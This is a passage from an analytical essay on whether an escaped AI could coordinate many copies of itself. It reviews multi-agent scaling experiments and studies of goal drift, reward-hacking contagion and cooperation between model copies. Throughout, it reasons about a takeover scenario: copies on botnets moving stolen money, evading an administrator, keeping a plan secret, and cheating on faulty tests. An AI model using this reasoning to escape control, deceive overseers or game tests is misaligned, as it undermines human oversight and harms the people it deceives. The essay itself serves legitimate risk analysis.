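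Teams also seemed to stop helping once a single agent could succeed more than about 45% of the time. Kim and colleagues call this their most robust result, but under their strictest statistical check, the link between team size and single-agent success is only "directional". With only six sets of tasks, it is hard to tell whether teams stopped helping because one agent already did well or because the work was hard to divide. Minecraft crafting, for example, was both sequential and fairly easy for one agent. In office work, the best teams gained slightly even though single agents succeeded 63% of the time. If the pattern is real, a more capable AI would gain less from copying itself for any given task, but could still gain on tasks that one copy usually fails.

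The structure of a team also affected how errors spread. Kim and colleagues used the agents' records to estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused. With a single agent as 1, the figure was 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralized, 5.1 for hybrid and 4.4 for centralized. A coordinator can catch mistakes that an independent team would pass into the final answer.

Independent teams failed 63% of the time, compared with 53% for single agents and 54% for centralized teams, so these figures don't mean that independent teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers. Once Kim and colleagues accounted for other measures, such as how efficiently a team used its turns, the error figure didn't help predict success. So checking is useful, but the resources it took cancelled out nearly all the benefit, at least on these budgets.

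The token budgets were tiny. A single agent took about 7 turns per attempt, which left it nearly 670 tokens per turn. Doubling the number of agents roughly tripled the number of turns. Kim and colleagues' formula predicts 157 turns for a team of ten, which leaves about 30 tokens per turn, barely enough for two sentences.

The experiment shows when it is better to divide a fixed amount of computing power among several agents than to give it all to one. An AI that captures more machines wouldn't have to split a fixed amount among its copies, because each new machine adds computing power. The experiment therefore probably overstates the losses for such an AI.

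### Larger budgets and larger teams

In June 2025, Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* described a product in which a lead agent plans the research, starts other agents to search for different parts of the answer, and combines what they find. On Anthropic's own test, a team of Claude Opus 4 leading smaller Claude Sonnet 4 agents did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone. This comparison is closer to the case of an AI that gains hardware, because the team could use more computation than a single agent.

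One task was to find all the board members of the information-technology companies in the S&P 500. The team found them by dividing up the companies, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed. The helpers hardly had to talk to each other, because one can look up Microsoft's board without knowing who sits on Apple's.

A team also typically uses nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent. Anthropic reports that a single agent uses about 4 times as many as an ordinary chat, and a team about 15 times as many. On a test of finding obscure facts online, the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the team's advantage may therefore come from doing more work rather than from being a team. But a single agent might not have been able to use so many tokens well, because a language model can attend to only a limited amount of text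 at once. The limit in this system was 200,000 tokens, and it applied to each helper separately.

This limit also restricts how many copies one leader can direct. A lead agent with room for 200,000 tokens could hold 400 reports of 500 tokens each, but would then have no room for its own plan. To lead a thousand copies, it would need middle managers to summarize the reports, and every summary would leave something out. An AI directing a large botnet would face the same problem.

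Communication also failed in more ordinary ways. Early versions of the system started as many as 50 helpers for simple questions, and the helpers distracted one another with updates. When the lead agent gave a brief instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one helper looked into the 2021 car chip crisis while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. Clearer instructions helped, and running searches in parallel cut the time for complex questions by up to 90%. But Anthropic thought such teams were a poor fit for tasks with many dependencies between agents, such as most coding.

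The lead agent also had to wait for all of its current helpers to finish before it could continue. If 1% of searches get badly stuck, a leader with five helpers has to wait for a stuck one about 5% of the time, a leader with a hundred helpers 63% of the time, and a leader with a thousand almost always. A better-designed system could continue without the stuck helpers, though Anthropic expected that this would make the agents' work harder to keep consistent.

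More recent experiments have varied the size of the team. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that, when agents built apps together, the number of tokens each agent used fell as teams grew to about eight agents, then rose. To see how this can happen, suppose an app takes 640,000 tokens of work, and each agent also spends 10,000 tokens keeping up with each of the others. With eight agents, each uses 80,000 tokens on its share of the work and 70,000 on keeping up, or 150,000 in total. With four or sixteen agents, each uses 190,000.

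Since the agents write at the same time, tokens per agent are a rough guide to how long the job takes. In this example, eight agents finish about four times as fast as one, but together they use 1.2 million tokens, nearly twice as many as one agent uses. Sixteen agents use 3 million tokens and take longer than eight, which is the kind of decline that Gunther's law describes.

Kim and colleagues found similar limits when they tested teams of up to nine agents. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. The stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with a smaller team when its agents debated one another, and it gained little from more than five agents when they worked under a coordinator. If every kind of work had such a low limit, a thousand copies would be useful only as a hundred or so separate teams.

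### The search through 1.9 billion protein clusters

Some work can use far more agents. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced that the company's agents had made a biological discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The agents were looking for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA.

*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes a search in which people gave the agents a single instruction, to find new systems involving these enzymes in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. The search then ran for 21.5 hours without human input, in 949 sessions that used 215.6 million tokens. One agent planned and carried out each task while a second reviewed its work, and agents could open new tasks as they went. They collected about 200,000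 clusters of the enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and wrote 19 reports for people to read.

While reading the DNA next to an unusual enzyme, one agent noted that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the scientific literature before filing its report. The pattern resembles part of CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists have adapted to edit genes. Nobody yet knows what the new system does.

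A search like this divides well because an agent can judge one stretch of DNA without knowing what is in the others. The agents needed to agree on very little while they worked, and their results are easy to combine because one discovery doesn't cancel another. The difficulty was the amount of reading. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that ordinary software sorts such data by features researchers choose in advance, so it misses oddities nobody thought to look for. An expert might notice them, but experts can't read databases that hold billions of sequences and double in size every four years.

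The speedup over a single agent was much smaller than the number of agents. At 100 tokens per second, one agent would take about 25 days to write 215.6 million tokens. By that measure, 949 sessions in 21.5 hours wrote only as much as about 28 agents working continuously. The sessions may not all have run at the same time, and agents often wait for programs to finish. A lone agent would have had to wait too, so the real speedup was probably somewhat more than 28-fold.

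How much credit the agents deserve is in dispute. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reported that a University of Copenhagen team had been sharing its research with Claude, and that one of the team's experts thought the new finding matched their work. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) identifies him as Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had kept drafts of his dissertation on a private Claude account and called the two results "essentially the same finding". Mestre doesn't accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, and says he couldn't prove it if it had. He thinks it more likely that the search relied on much more existing knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. Anthropic has said Claude was not trained on user transcripts and that its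 biology team can't access them.

Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, also thought the people involved mattered. He told CNN that such systems do "grunt work" very well if specialists direct them, and pointed out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Recul reports Anthropic's position that people supplied only the first prompt and the later laboratory work. Outsiders can't yet compare the two because Mestre's research is unpublished.

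If Mestre is right, the search is weaker evidence that an AI can choose a promising question by itself. But hundreds of sessions still worked through the data for most of a day without human help, and an escaped AI could divide a search in the same way. The search also illustrates how labour can make up for a lack of exceptional ability. One agent noticed the repeats, and the others helped mainly by making it likely that some agent would look in the right place.

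### Searches and chains

The DNA search, the 90% gain in Anthropic's research system and the 81% gain in financial analysis suggest that a thousand copies would be powerful, while the Minecraft teams, the slight losses in fixing software and the app-building teams that did best with eight agents suggest that they would add little. The results differ largely because of how much each step of the work depends on earlier steps.

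A long proof is a highly sequential task. Suppose it has 100 steps, each relying on the one before, and that an attempt at a step takes an hour and succeeds 10% of the time. A single copy needs about 1,000 hours, or six weeks. If fifty copies attempt the same step at once, at least one nearly always succeeds, so they finish the proof in just over 100 hours. Another 950 copies would save only about half an hour, because the 100 steps must still be done in order and each takes at least an hour. By contrast, a thousand copies given 1,000 unrelated one-hour problems would attempt them all in the first hour.

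So copies can help to a limited extent even with a strict chain. They may also start on later steps by guessing the results of earlier ones, much as a small model predicts tokens ahead of a large one in speculative decoding. Many proofs aren't strict chains. If the longest run of dependent steps is 20, enough copies could finish the same proof in about 20 hours.

All this assumes that the copies can tell when a step is right. A proof-checking program can check the steps of a mathematical proof. A plan for deceiving a suspicious administrator has no such check, and trying out a step may reveal the whole plan. Fifty copies can still propose fifty next moves, but they have to choose one, and a vote doesn't help much if they all misjudge people in the same way.

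A longer plan also has more steps that can go wrong. If each of 100 steps has a 99% chance of being right, the whole plan has a 37% chance of being right. If a second copy reviews every step and catches nine errors in ten, this rises to 90%. A reviewer with the same weights as the planner would probably catch fewer, since it may miss the same errors. Even so, a few extra copies used as reviewers might improve a long plan more than hundreds used to write parts of it.

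An escaped AI could use as many copies as it could run for searches such as testing passwords. But deciding when to reveal itself, or how to respond if one of its servers suddenly goes offline, takes reasoning whose steps depend on one another, and a thousand copies could do that only a little better than a few.

### What distance would add

The agents in these studies mostly worked within a data centre, on models that companies run on fast hardware, so their losses came from dividing the work and communicating about it. Those losses would have been almost the same over longer distances. Kim and colleagues' centralized teams took about 28 turns per attempt, and an attempt takes 48 seconds to write at 100 tokens per second. Waiting on every turn for a message to go halfway around the world and back would add less than 6 seconds.

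These results support the dilution argument's third premise for some tasks, since adding agents sometimes makes a team worse. But a company running a thousand copies in one building would have the same problem, so the results don't show that an AI becomes weaker by *spreading*. They are better evidence against scenarios in which a company's AI improves very quickly because it has so many copies, wherever those copies run.

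Kim and colleagues suggest that teams might be more effective if models could share their activations directly. Agents currently have to put their reasoning into words for one another, and a short message leaves most of it out. Sharing activations might lose less, but it takes much more bandwidth than sending text, so the distance between computers would start to matter again.

Two copies with the same weights compute essentially the same activations when they read the same text. One copy can send another the full record of its work, including its reasoning, and the second can recreate the first's internal state by reading it. A record of 200,000 tokens is about 800 kilobytes, which a home connection can upload in a fraction of a second. But the receiving copy still has to read it all, and that fills its entire context window in a system like Anthropic's. The records of a thousand such copies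 would contain 200 million tokens, far more than any one copy could fit in its context window, even if they all ran on computers in the same room.

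## Whether copies keep the same goals

If an AI runs complete copies of itself, the dilution argument depends mainly on its fourth premise, that the copies diverge and stop acting as one.

### Three meanings of "coherent"

People who argue about whether a spread-out AI would stay "coherent" use the word in at least three ways. They may mean that the AI has a unified experience, as a person normally does. They may mean that it consistently pursues one set of goals, or only that its parts coordinate their actions, whatever each part feels or wants.

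A takeover needs coordinated action. Hernán Cortés conquered the Aztec capital in 1521 with fewer than a thousand Spaniards and a far larger army of Tlaxcalans and other local peoples, who had their own reasons for fighting. During the campaign he had to march back toward the coast to fight another Spanish force, which the governor of Cuba had sent to arrest him. The conquerors won even though they had no common experience and shared only some goals.

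Shared goals matter more if the attackers have to keep a secret for long. If each of 200 copies independently has a 1% chance of revealing the plan to humans, there is an 87% chance that at least one will. But copies with the same weights probably wouldn't decide independently, so either very few or a great many would reveal it.

Unity of experience matters least, partly because a program can transfer money or disable a firewall without feeling anything. Takahashi's argument about slow reactions draws on integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed. As Takahashi explains it, a system has one experience, rather than several separate ones, only if its parts are informationally coupled, which means roughly that the state of each part reveals a good deal about the states of the others. Two copies that exchange a few pages of text an hour are barely coupled in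 this way. But Tononi and his colleague Christof Koch argue that ordinary digital computers have almost no experience, whatever software they run, so by their theory an AI that spread out would have hardly any unity of experience to lose.

The philosopher Susan Schneider expects connected systems to merge into larger agents. In *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (2024), she argues that AI services, search engines, sensors and their human users are linking up into planet-wide networks that adapt as wholes, as an economy or a flock of birds does. Such a network might come to set goals and act on them without anyone planning it. Schneider calls it "agential" because it could act independently, for instance by attacking other networks or evading human control, even without beliefs, desires or consciousness.

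Schneider finds it hard to tell whether any existing network fits this description, but thinks one probably will within five to ten years. Schneider gives no measure of how closely services must be connected to count as one agent, and warns that competing AI services could form "warring factions" as well as alliances, so connected systems may not share the same goals.

### Why copies might diverge

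Running a model doesn't change its weights, so two copies at first differ only in their instructions and in what they have read and written, but that difference can grow large. A copy that writes 100 tokens per second fills a context window of 200,000 tokens in about 33 minutes, so in a month it has to start afresh about 1,300 times, each time from notes written before the restart. If a copy in Frankfurt spends the month moving stolen money while one in Singapore spends it evading an administrator, they will end up with very different notes and may also come to disagree about what matters most.

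Retraining can make the copies' goals diverge further. If each copy trains on its own experience, their weights diverge, and anyone who captures a copy can train it to pursue a different goal. Copies may conflict even if their goals are identically worded, because a goal like "Keep my server running" refers to a different server for each copy. Two copies with this goal may fight over the money to rent a server.

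In *God Hates Singletons* (Palladium, 2023), Wolf Tivy, an editor at the magazine, makes a much broader case for divergence. "Singleton" is Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. Tivy thinks a singleton would lose both its unity and its values, because no mind or government has ever kept either for long.

Success can make a value unclear by changing the world in which it made sense. Tivy writes that eighteenth-century Americans had a clear idea of liberty, but that the society they built has made the idea ambiguous. An AI that transformed the world faster would outgrow its concepts faster. A large agent also has to give its parts specialized jobs, and the parts then develop conflicting interests, as armies, spy agencies and rich cities do, even if they agree on ultimate values. They can't settle every disagreement by argument, because sometimes the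 only way to compare two ways of organizing industry is to build both, and the two then compete for space and materials. An outside enemy often holds such factions together, but an agent that rules the world has none.

Tivy also suspects, on mathematical grounds, that no agent could provably keep its goals and cooperate with its own copies. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute spent years looking for such an agent, whose "us-west" and "us-east" data centres would never end up in armed conflict. They kept running into theorems by Kurt Gödel, Martin Löb and others that limit what a formal system can prove about itself.

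The mathematics doesn't support that much. People cooperate all the time without proofs, and Löb's theorem can actually help. In 2014, Patrick LaVictoire and colleagues, several of them from the same institute, studied a program that reads its opponent's code and cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it. When two of these programs meet, each seems to be waiting for the other, but Löb's theorem guarantees that the proof exists, and both cooperate. (Nobody can yet prove anything of the kind about a large neural network.)

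Tivy's other reasons assume that AIs will resemble human minds and governments, whose members nobody can copy or reset. They also apply mainly to the period after a takeover. By Tivy's own account, minds and governments do hold together, more or less, while they pursue a narrow aim against outside resistance, and fall apart once the resistance ends. Copies fighting humans would have a narrow aim and plenty of resistance. If they quarrelled only after winning, their victims would gain nothing from it, and Tivy doesn't suggest otherwise: "If AGI works, it will cause human extinction." (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.)

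### What could hold them together

Two copies that read the same text compute nearly the same thing, so each can predict the other's decision by working out its own. If a copy in Frankfurt loses contact with one in Singapore, it can work out what it would do in the other's position. No two people can predict each other this well. The predictions get worse the longer the copies have been reading different things, so they have a reason to exchange notes often.

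An AI can also undo drift. If a copy begins to act strangely, another copy can delete its notes and restart it from the original weights and instructions. An employer can't reset an unreliable employee this way. However, the restarted copy loses what it has learned, and another copy has to notice the drift first, which may not happen if they have all drifted the same way. A copy might also refuse to let another reset it, especially if each thinks the other has drifted.

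### Drift over long tasks

In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested whether four models kept to their assigned goals while running a simulated investment fund. An agent might be told to maximize profit while emails and news stories pressed it to reduce emissions, or the reverse. They scored drift from 0, meaning the agent invested as faithfully as it did without pressure, to 1, the strongest possible drift. When the instructions only stated that the goal was profit, the models scored between 0.51 and 0.93. More forceful instructions reduced drift considerably. In the hardest test, the best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens, though every model drifted to some extent. They also found signs that, as the record of past actions grew, the agents increasingly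 continued the patterns in it.

Newer models drift less on their own. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran a similar simulation and found practically no drift over 30 rounds of trading in any model except the old GPT-4o mini. They then had the newer models take over a fund after GPT-4o mini had drifted for 30 rounds. Two models that had been steady alone, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, continued in the wrong direction. Others recognized the right goal but didn't fully carry it out. In a related test, for example, several models invested new money correctly but never sold the unsuitable stocks they had inherited. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted the inherited drift. Most models recovered in a simulated emergency room, where they only had to put patients in order, so the effect depends a good deal on the task.

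An escaped AI would rely on handovers like these. Copies could stay consistent by sharing full records of their work, but the records might spread one copy's drift to all the others. Long records can also make a copy hard to redirect. When Menon and colleagues changed a model's instructions partway through its own run, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal.

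In both studies the goal came from written instructions. A goal trained into the weights may well be harder to change, because the weights stay the same after every handover.

### When copies imitate one another

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied reward hacking, which means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Vaid ran 17 experiments, fixing the design and predictions for each in advance, with 20,111 agents, most of them copies of one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass, and was told not to cheat and to report the problem if it couldn't finish honestly. A cheating agent might write a program that recognized the faulty test and returned the wrong answer the test required.

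When agents worked alone, 7% of them cheated. In teams that shared a record of past submissions, 94% of those who saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Some of this gap may arise because a problem that tempts one copy to cheat probably tempts others. When Vaid controlled what was in the record, which made for a cleaner comparison, a single accepted cheat raised the rate from 44% to 96%. The 44% rate is probably so far above 7% because these agents were told that the system would accept any program that passed the visible tests. In another experiment, that statement was enough to make 30 of 68 lone agents cheat.

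Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. No work was marked as accepted. Cheating still rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent. Overall, 44% of the agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

The agents behaved more alike after reading one another's work, which is evidence against the idea that copies simply drift apart. But they converged on a shortcut that all of them had been told not to take. The same process could keep an escaped AI's copies alike while moving the whole group away from its original goal. It could also spoil a careful plan. If one copy got away with a noisy break-in and recorded it as a success, others might imitate it, and defenders would soon notice.

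Correcting the agents only partly worked. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw the code cheated. Early warnings from honest agents held cheating in the networks to 12% instead of 30%, but once the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

Handing the work to a fresh agent worked better. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat 70% of the time on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents without that history. The rate was 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. An AI might therefore remove most of a bad habit by replacing the copy that has it, as long as the replacement doesn't read the full record.

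Vaid tested only programming problems with one faulty test, so other kinds of misbehaviour may not spread as easily. Models also differ greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time.

### When copies disagree by chance

Copies can also act differently without any drift. A language model usually picks each token partly at random, so two copies with the same instructions may give different answers.

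Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a machine-learning researcher, suggested in an essay that more intelligent agents are generally less coherent, meaning that they behave less consistently. Eleven scientists ranked 60 animals, people, organizations and AI models, some judging intelligence and others coherence. Within each category, the more intelligent entities tended to rank as less coherent. But the scientists disagreed widely about coherence, and Sohl-Dickstein acknowledged that a less coherent agent may still achieve more. For example, an agent with ten times the ability that applies half as large a share of it coherently would get five times as much done.

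Three years later, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned the idea into a measurement. They usually gave a model each task at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

When a model attempts the same task repeatedly, bias is the error that all the attempts share, such as a preference for the same wrong answer, and variance is the error that changes from one attempt to the next. Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as variance's share of the total error. Each attempt is in effect a separate copy of the model, so variance also measures how much copies disagree before they have had time to drift.

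Models became less coherent as they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions they were often no better or slightly worse. Copies of a very capable AI might therefore agree on simple tasks but diverge on long, difficult ones, such as planning a takeover.

Copies could reduce the scatter in their answers by averaging them. Averaging E independent answers divides the variance by E and leaves the bias unchanged, and Hägele and colleagues confirmed this for OpenAI's o4-mini with groups of up to 32. If bias² is 0.1 and variance is 0.3, variance makes up 75% of the error. With 30 copies, the variance falls to 0.01 and its share to 9%. The group is then much more consistent than any one copy, including in pursuing any mistaken goal the copies share. Hägele and colleagues consider averaging impractical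 for actions in the world, because an agent usually can't undo an action and try again. Copies could still vote before an important action, though they might not know in advance which actions will be important.

A LessWrong post, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026), objects that this measure has little to do with coherence in the ordinary sense. A model that is nearly always right would count as highly incoherent if its few mistakes were random, and a rock, which does the same thing every time, would count as perfectly coherent. Someone replying for the researchers agreed that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name and that some of the writing had overstated what the results meant for superintelligence.

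Other LessWrong writers doubted that incoherence would make an AI safe. One participant in the discussion of Sohl-Dickstein's essay, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, said it seems to assume that an agent can harm a weaker one only by being more coherent, and called the argument, put that way, "obviously wrong". *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* recommends asking instead how much a system influences its surroundings. A commenter on the 2026 post gave the example of Google, which can do vastly more now than when it had fewer than ten employees, though its parts are probably less coordinated.

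### Cooperation between copies that want different things

Copies whose goals have drifted apart may still have reason to work together. Researchers often study this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Suppose each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting earns a player more points whatever the other does, so two self-interested players end up with 1 point each when they could have had 3.

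A copy has a reason to think differently. If its partner is sure to choose as it does, it gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. If the partner makes the same choice with probability p, cooperating earns 3p on average and defecting earns p + 5(1 − p), so cooperating is better when p is above 5/7, or about 71%. Philosophers dispute this reasoning, because one player's choice doesn't cause the other's.

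Many language models do reason along these lines. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, had nine models play the game once against a partner and told them how similar the partner was, from 0 to 100%. Without this information, every model except GPT-4o nearly always defected. Six of the nine switched to full cooperation between 60% and 80% similarity, and the reasons they gave were mostly about their own gain.

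The other models were less reliable. GPT-5.4 mini defected even when its partner was 100% similar. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but never at higher levels. These rates are rough because each setting had only ten trials.

It doesn't always help to tell a model that it is playing against itself. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, used a game in which players decide how many of their 10 points to put into a common pool each round. When both players had instructions to value the common good, GPT-4o contributed 2.3 points less if it believed its partner was GPT-4o than if it believed it was "another AI agent". When both had instructions to be selfish, it contributed 3 points more. After Long and Teplica reworded and shortened the instructions, both differences fell below half a point. (The partner in these games was really Claude Sonnet 4.)

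Mixed groups may cooperate worse than groups of identical copies. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that several large models always cooperated with copies of themselves in the prisoner's dilemma, but defected when paired with an 8-billion-parameter model that usually defected. This could be a problem for an AI that runs its full-sized model in a data centre and smaller ones on stolen laptops.

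Cooperation also gets harder as the group grows. Kundu and colleagues prove that exact copies that take their similarity into account will settle on the best outcome available when everyone acts alike. But exact copies must have the same model, numerical precision, surrounding software and prompt, so two copies with a month of different notes don't qualify. For copies that are merely similar, Kundu and colleagues prove that each one falls short of the best outcome by at most

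R × (1 − b^(n − 1))

R is the gap between the highest and lowest possible payoffs, n is the number of copies, and b is the chance that any given other copy would make the same change of strategy. If b is 0.99, the loss is at most 1% of R with two copies, 63% with a hundred, and nearly 100% with a thousand, at which point the guarantee rules out almost no loss.

This loss is a worst case, and it needn't arise in games that meet a further condition. A thousand copies might cooperate well without any guarantee, but to guarantee a loss below 10% they would need a b of about 0.9999. An AI could try to keep its copies that similar by resetting them often, but each reset would erase some of what they had learned about the machines they were meant to control.
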